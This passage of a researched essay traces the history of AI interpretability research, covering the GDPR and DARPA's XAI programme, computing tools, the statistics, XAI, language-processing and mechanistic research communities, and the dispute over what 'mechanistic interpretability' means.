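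The GDPR can't have started this research, though it may well have encouraged the flood of papers after 2018. Saliency maps appeared in 2013, and LIME a few months before the EU adopted the regulation. Earlier laws had also required explanations. The EU's 1995 data protection directive entitled people to know the logic behind automated decisions about them, and US lenders had been required to give reasons since the 1970s. Neither law produced much research on explaining neural networks, and lenders could comply by using scorecards. Because most decisions of this kind rely on tabular data, legal pressure explains the demand for SHAP much better than the demand for explanations of image networks.

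The other well-known source of demand was the US defence agency DARPA. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reports that the agency designed the programme in 2015 and that the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, manage them and trust them to the right degree. David Gunning's programme update of November 2017 lists questions a user should be able to answer, such as why the system did one thing and not another, when it will fail, and how to correct an error. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes work on more explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

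In the teams' experiments, users generally preferred a system that explained its decisions, but the explanations took effort to read and improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021) gives one team's lessons from the programme. Explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation, and many agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain usefully. This warning is sensible because an explanation presupposes that the system has a stable way of doing the task.

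The timing of DARPA's funding matches the rise of the term "explainable artificial intelligence" more closely than the start of the research itself. Web of Science lists two papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2017 and 22 for 2018, just after the funding began. The GDPR took effect in the same period, so these counts can't separate its influence from DARPA's.

Concern about the safety of advanced AI came later still. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how people from outside language processing, and sometimes from outside machine learning, took up interpretability after 2020 because they feared that language models might threaten humanity's existence and hoped that understanding them would help. The MATS training programme has brought in many newcomers since 2021, and charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants. These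 developments came too late to explain the saliency maps of 2013, but they explain a good deal about who works on the insides of language models now.

### Did researchers have the means?

A third possibility, that people wanted to explain networks but lacked the tools, seems unlikely for the simplest methods. Backpropagation dates from the 1980s, and a saliency map needs only one backward pass. Anyone who could train a network like AlexNet, which took five to six days on two graphics cards, had enough computing power to explain its predictions this way.

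New software made interpretability research easier. Researchers often used to work out derivatives by hand and write separate code for each network. Theano, which a group in Montreal released around 2010, computed gradients automatically, as did TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2017). A student could then try a new explanation method in an afternoon. From about 2014, people could also download trained networks instead of training their own, so groups without much hardware could do this research too.

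Access matters more for methods that use a network's internals. Every model named in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of mechanistic interpretability milestones from 2020 to 2023 was either public, such as GPT-2, or small enough for researchers to train themselves. Outsiders could send prompts to GPT-3 but had no access to its activations. Most universities also lacked the computing power to build a dictionary with millions of entries for a commercial model.

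A lack of means explains why some methods came when they did and why AI companies lead part of the field, but not why there were so few papers before 2012. In the 1990s researchers had networks small enough to study, working methods and critics who asked for explanations. They lacked a network that clearly beat the alternatives on a task people cared about. The success of deep learning is therefore the best single explanation for the late start. Dates alone can't fully separate it from the lack of means, because graphics cards and better software made deep networks work and also made them easier to study.

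### Four groups

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three threads of research by their aims. One tries to build models that people can read. Another asks why a model made a particular decision, and the most recent asks how a model solves a whole class of problems. These aims partly match four groups of people:

| Group | Typical venues | Main motive | Evidence they look for |
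|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians and data miners | Statistics journals, data-mining conferences | Learning about the data, safe decisions | Error on new cases, estimates of uncertainty |
| XAI | AI conferences, conferences on human–computer interaction | Users who know when to trust a system | Fidelity to the model, experiments with users |
| Interpretability in language processing | Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | What networks learn about language | Baselines and control tasks, later also interventions |
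| Mechanistic interpretability | Company reports, blogs, forums, later machine-learning conferences | AI safety, curiosity | Changes inside the model that alter its output as predicted |

The borders are loose. Caruana's work fits the first two rows, and many people in the last two use the same methods.

Statisticians tend to worry about patterns that arise by chance. Molnar and colleagues complain that most explanation methods report a score without its uncertainty, and that most importance measures don't correct for testing many columns at once. If someone tests all 46 columns of the pneumonia data with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two columns will look important even if none of them is. Molnar and colleagues also warn against assuming that the features a model uses to predict an outcome cause that outcome. Wet ground helps to predict rain tomorrow because it is a sign of rain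 today, but watering the ground doesn't make rain more likely.

XAI researchers usually explain one prediction, or one aspect of a model, to one kind of user. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. They object that it doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, which they think people need to know to judge whether the system is safe. The criticism is fair for questions about safety in general, but a rejected loan applicant has little use for a complete account of the lender's model.

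The language group formed around 2016, when Tal Linzen and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks could predict "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. The BlackboxNLP workshop followed in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own track at the main conference.

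The mechanistic group started with images. Chris Olah and his colleagues published their work on circuits in 2020 and 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal with interactive diagrams. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency maps, which had lost credibility after results like the sanity checks. In 2021 several of the researchers moved to the new company Anthropic and turned to language models. They compared interpreting a network to reconstructing a program's source code from the version the computer runs.

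One of their best-known findings explains how a language model continues a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". Some attention heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it, so the model predicts "B". Together they form what Anthropic calls induction heads. Researchers in language processing had already classified single heads by their behaviour, but this work showed how heads work in pairs.

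The groups were separate partly because researchers who worked on images seldom read research on language. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences, which publish research on language. Circuits were a new idea in computer vision, but when Olah's group moved to language models, it entered a field where people had been looking inside networks for five years.

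### The argument over "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning steps that carry part of the change from input to output
- any research on a network's activations or weights
- any research by people from the mechanistic community
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

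They argue that the technical meanings don't explain how people actually use the term. A probe for grammar counts as inspecting activations, but whether anyone called it mechanistic depended largely on who had trained it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed this method as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with it. Two earlier papers, both from 2020, had already used the method on neural networks. Gradient-based attributions, which the term "mechanistic" was coined to exclude, have also come back as a tool for finding circuits.

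Until mid-2023, the mechanistic group mostly shared its results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many language processing researchers therefore didn't know the group existed, and the mechanistic researchers may have assumed that these researchers weren't on the forums because they weren't interested.

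When the mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, others complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on controlling language models through their activations ignored about five years of directly relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the reading lists in popular guides to the field started with work from 2021 or 2022, although researchers in language processing had been learning sparse representations since at least 2018. The newcomers also repeated old debates, such as whether finding information in a layer proves that the network uses it.

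The usual defence, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report it, is that detailed accounts of mechanisms give deeper insight than the earlier studies did. That is true of the induction heads, but much less so of another linear probe. Rediscovery can also be useful, because a method that gives similar results on a much larger model has passed a test. But readers can't recognise it as a test if the paper doesn't mention the original.

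Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the language group, so their history gives one side's view, though they discussed it with Olah and Nanda. They credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity, and suggest that many language-processing researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label because it attracted students and funders.

### Have the groups merged?

The two groups that study language models have moved much closer. Mueller's 2024 survey already had both Belinkov and an Anthropic researcher as co-authors. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities worked together on the review by Sharkey and colleagues. In 2025 BlackboxNLP asked participants to find circuits in language models, using a benchmark that Mueller, Wiegreffe and others had built to compare mechanistic methods. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which has "mechanistic interpretability"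 in its title and includes Hinton's family trees, Elman's sentences and Giles's automata in that field's history.

The term has broadened along with the group. In a discussion of a LessWrong post about the changing meaning of "mech interp", one reader asked whether people really apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another said they do and pointed to the posters at the ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

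Agreement on standards of evidence has come more slowly. Mueller and colleagues found that most studies still tested their results in their own way, which makes methods hard to compare. They want researchers to confirm findings by intervening in the network, and point out that sparse autoencoders alone only find correlations. Barez and colleagues cite several calls from 2025 and 2026 for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Molnar's team had asked for much the same in 2020.

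There is less sign that the statisticians and XAI researchers have joined in. *What is mechanistic interpretability* introduced the subject to readers of Molnar's newsletter. It relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history to explain where the term suddenly came from if it is "only" interpretability for one type of model.
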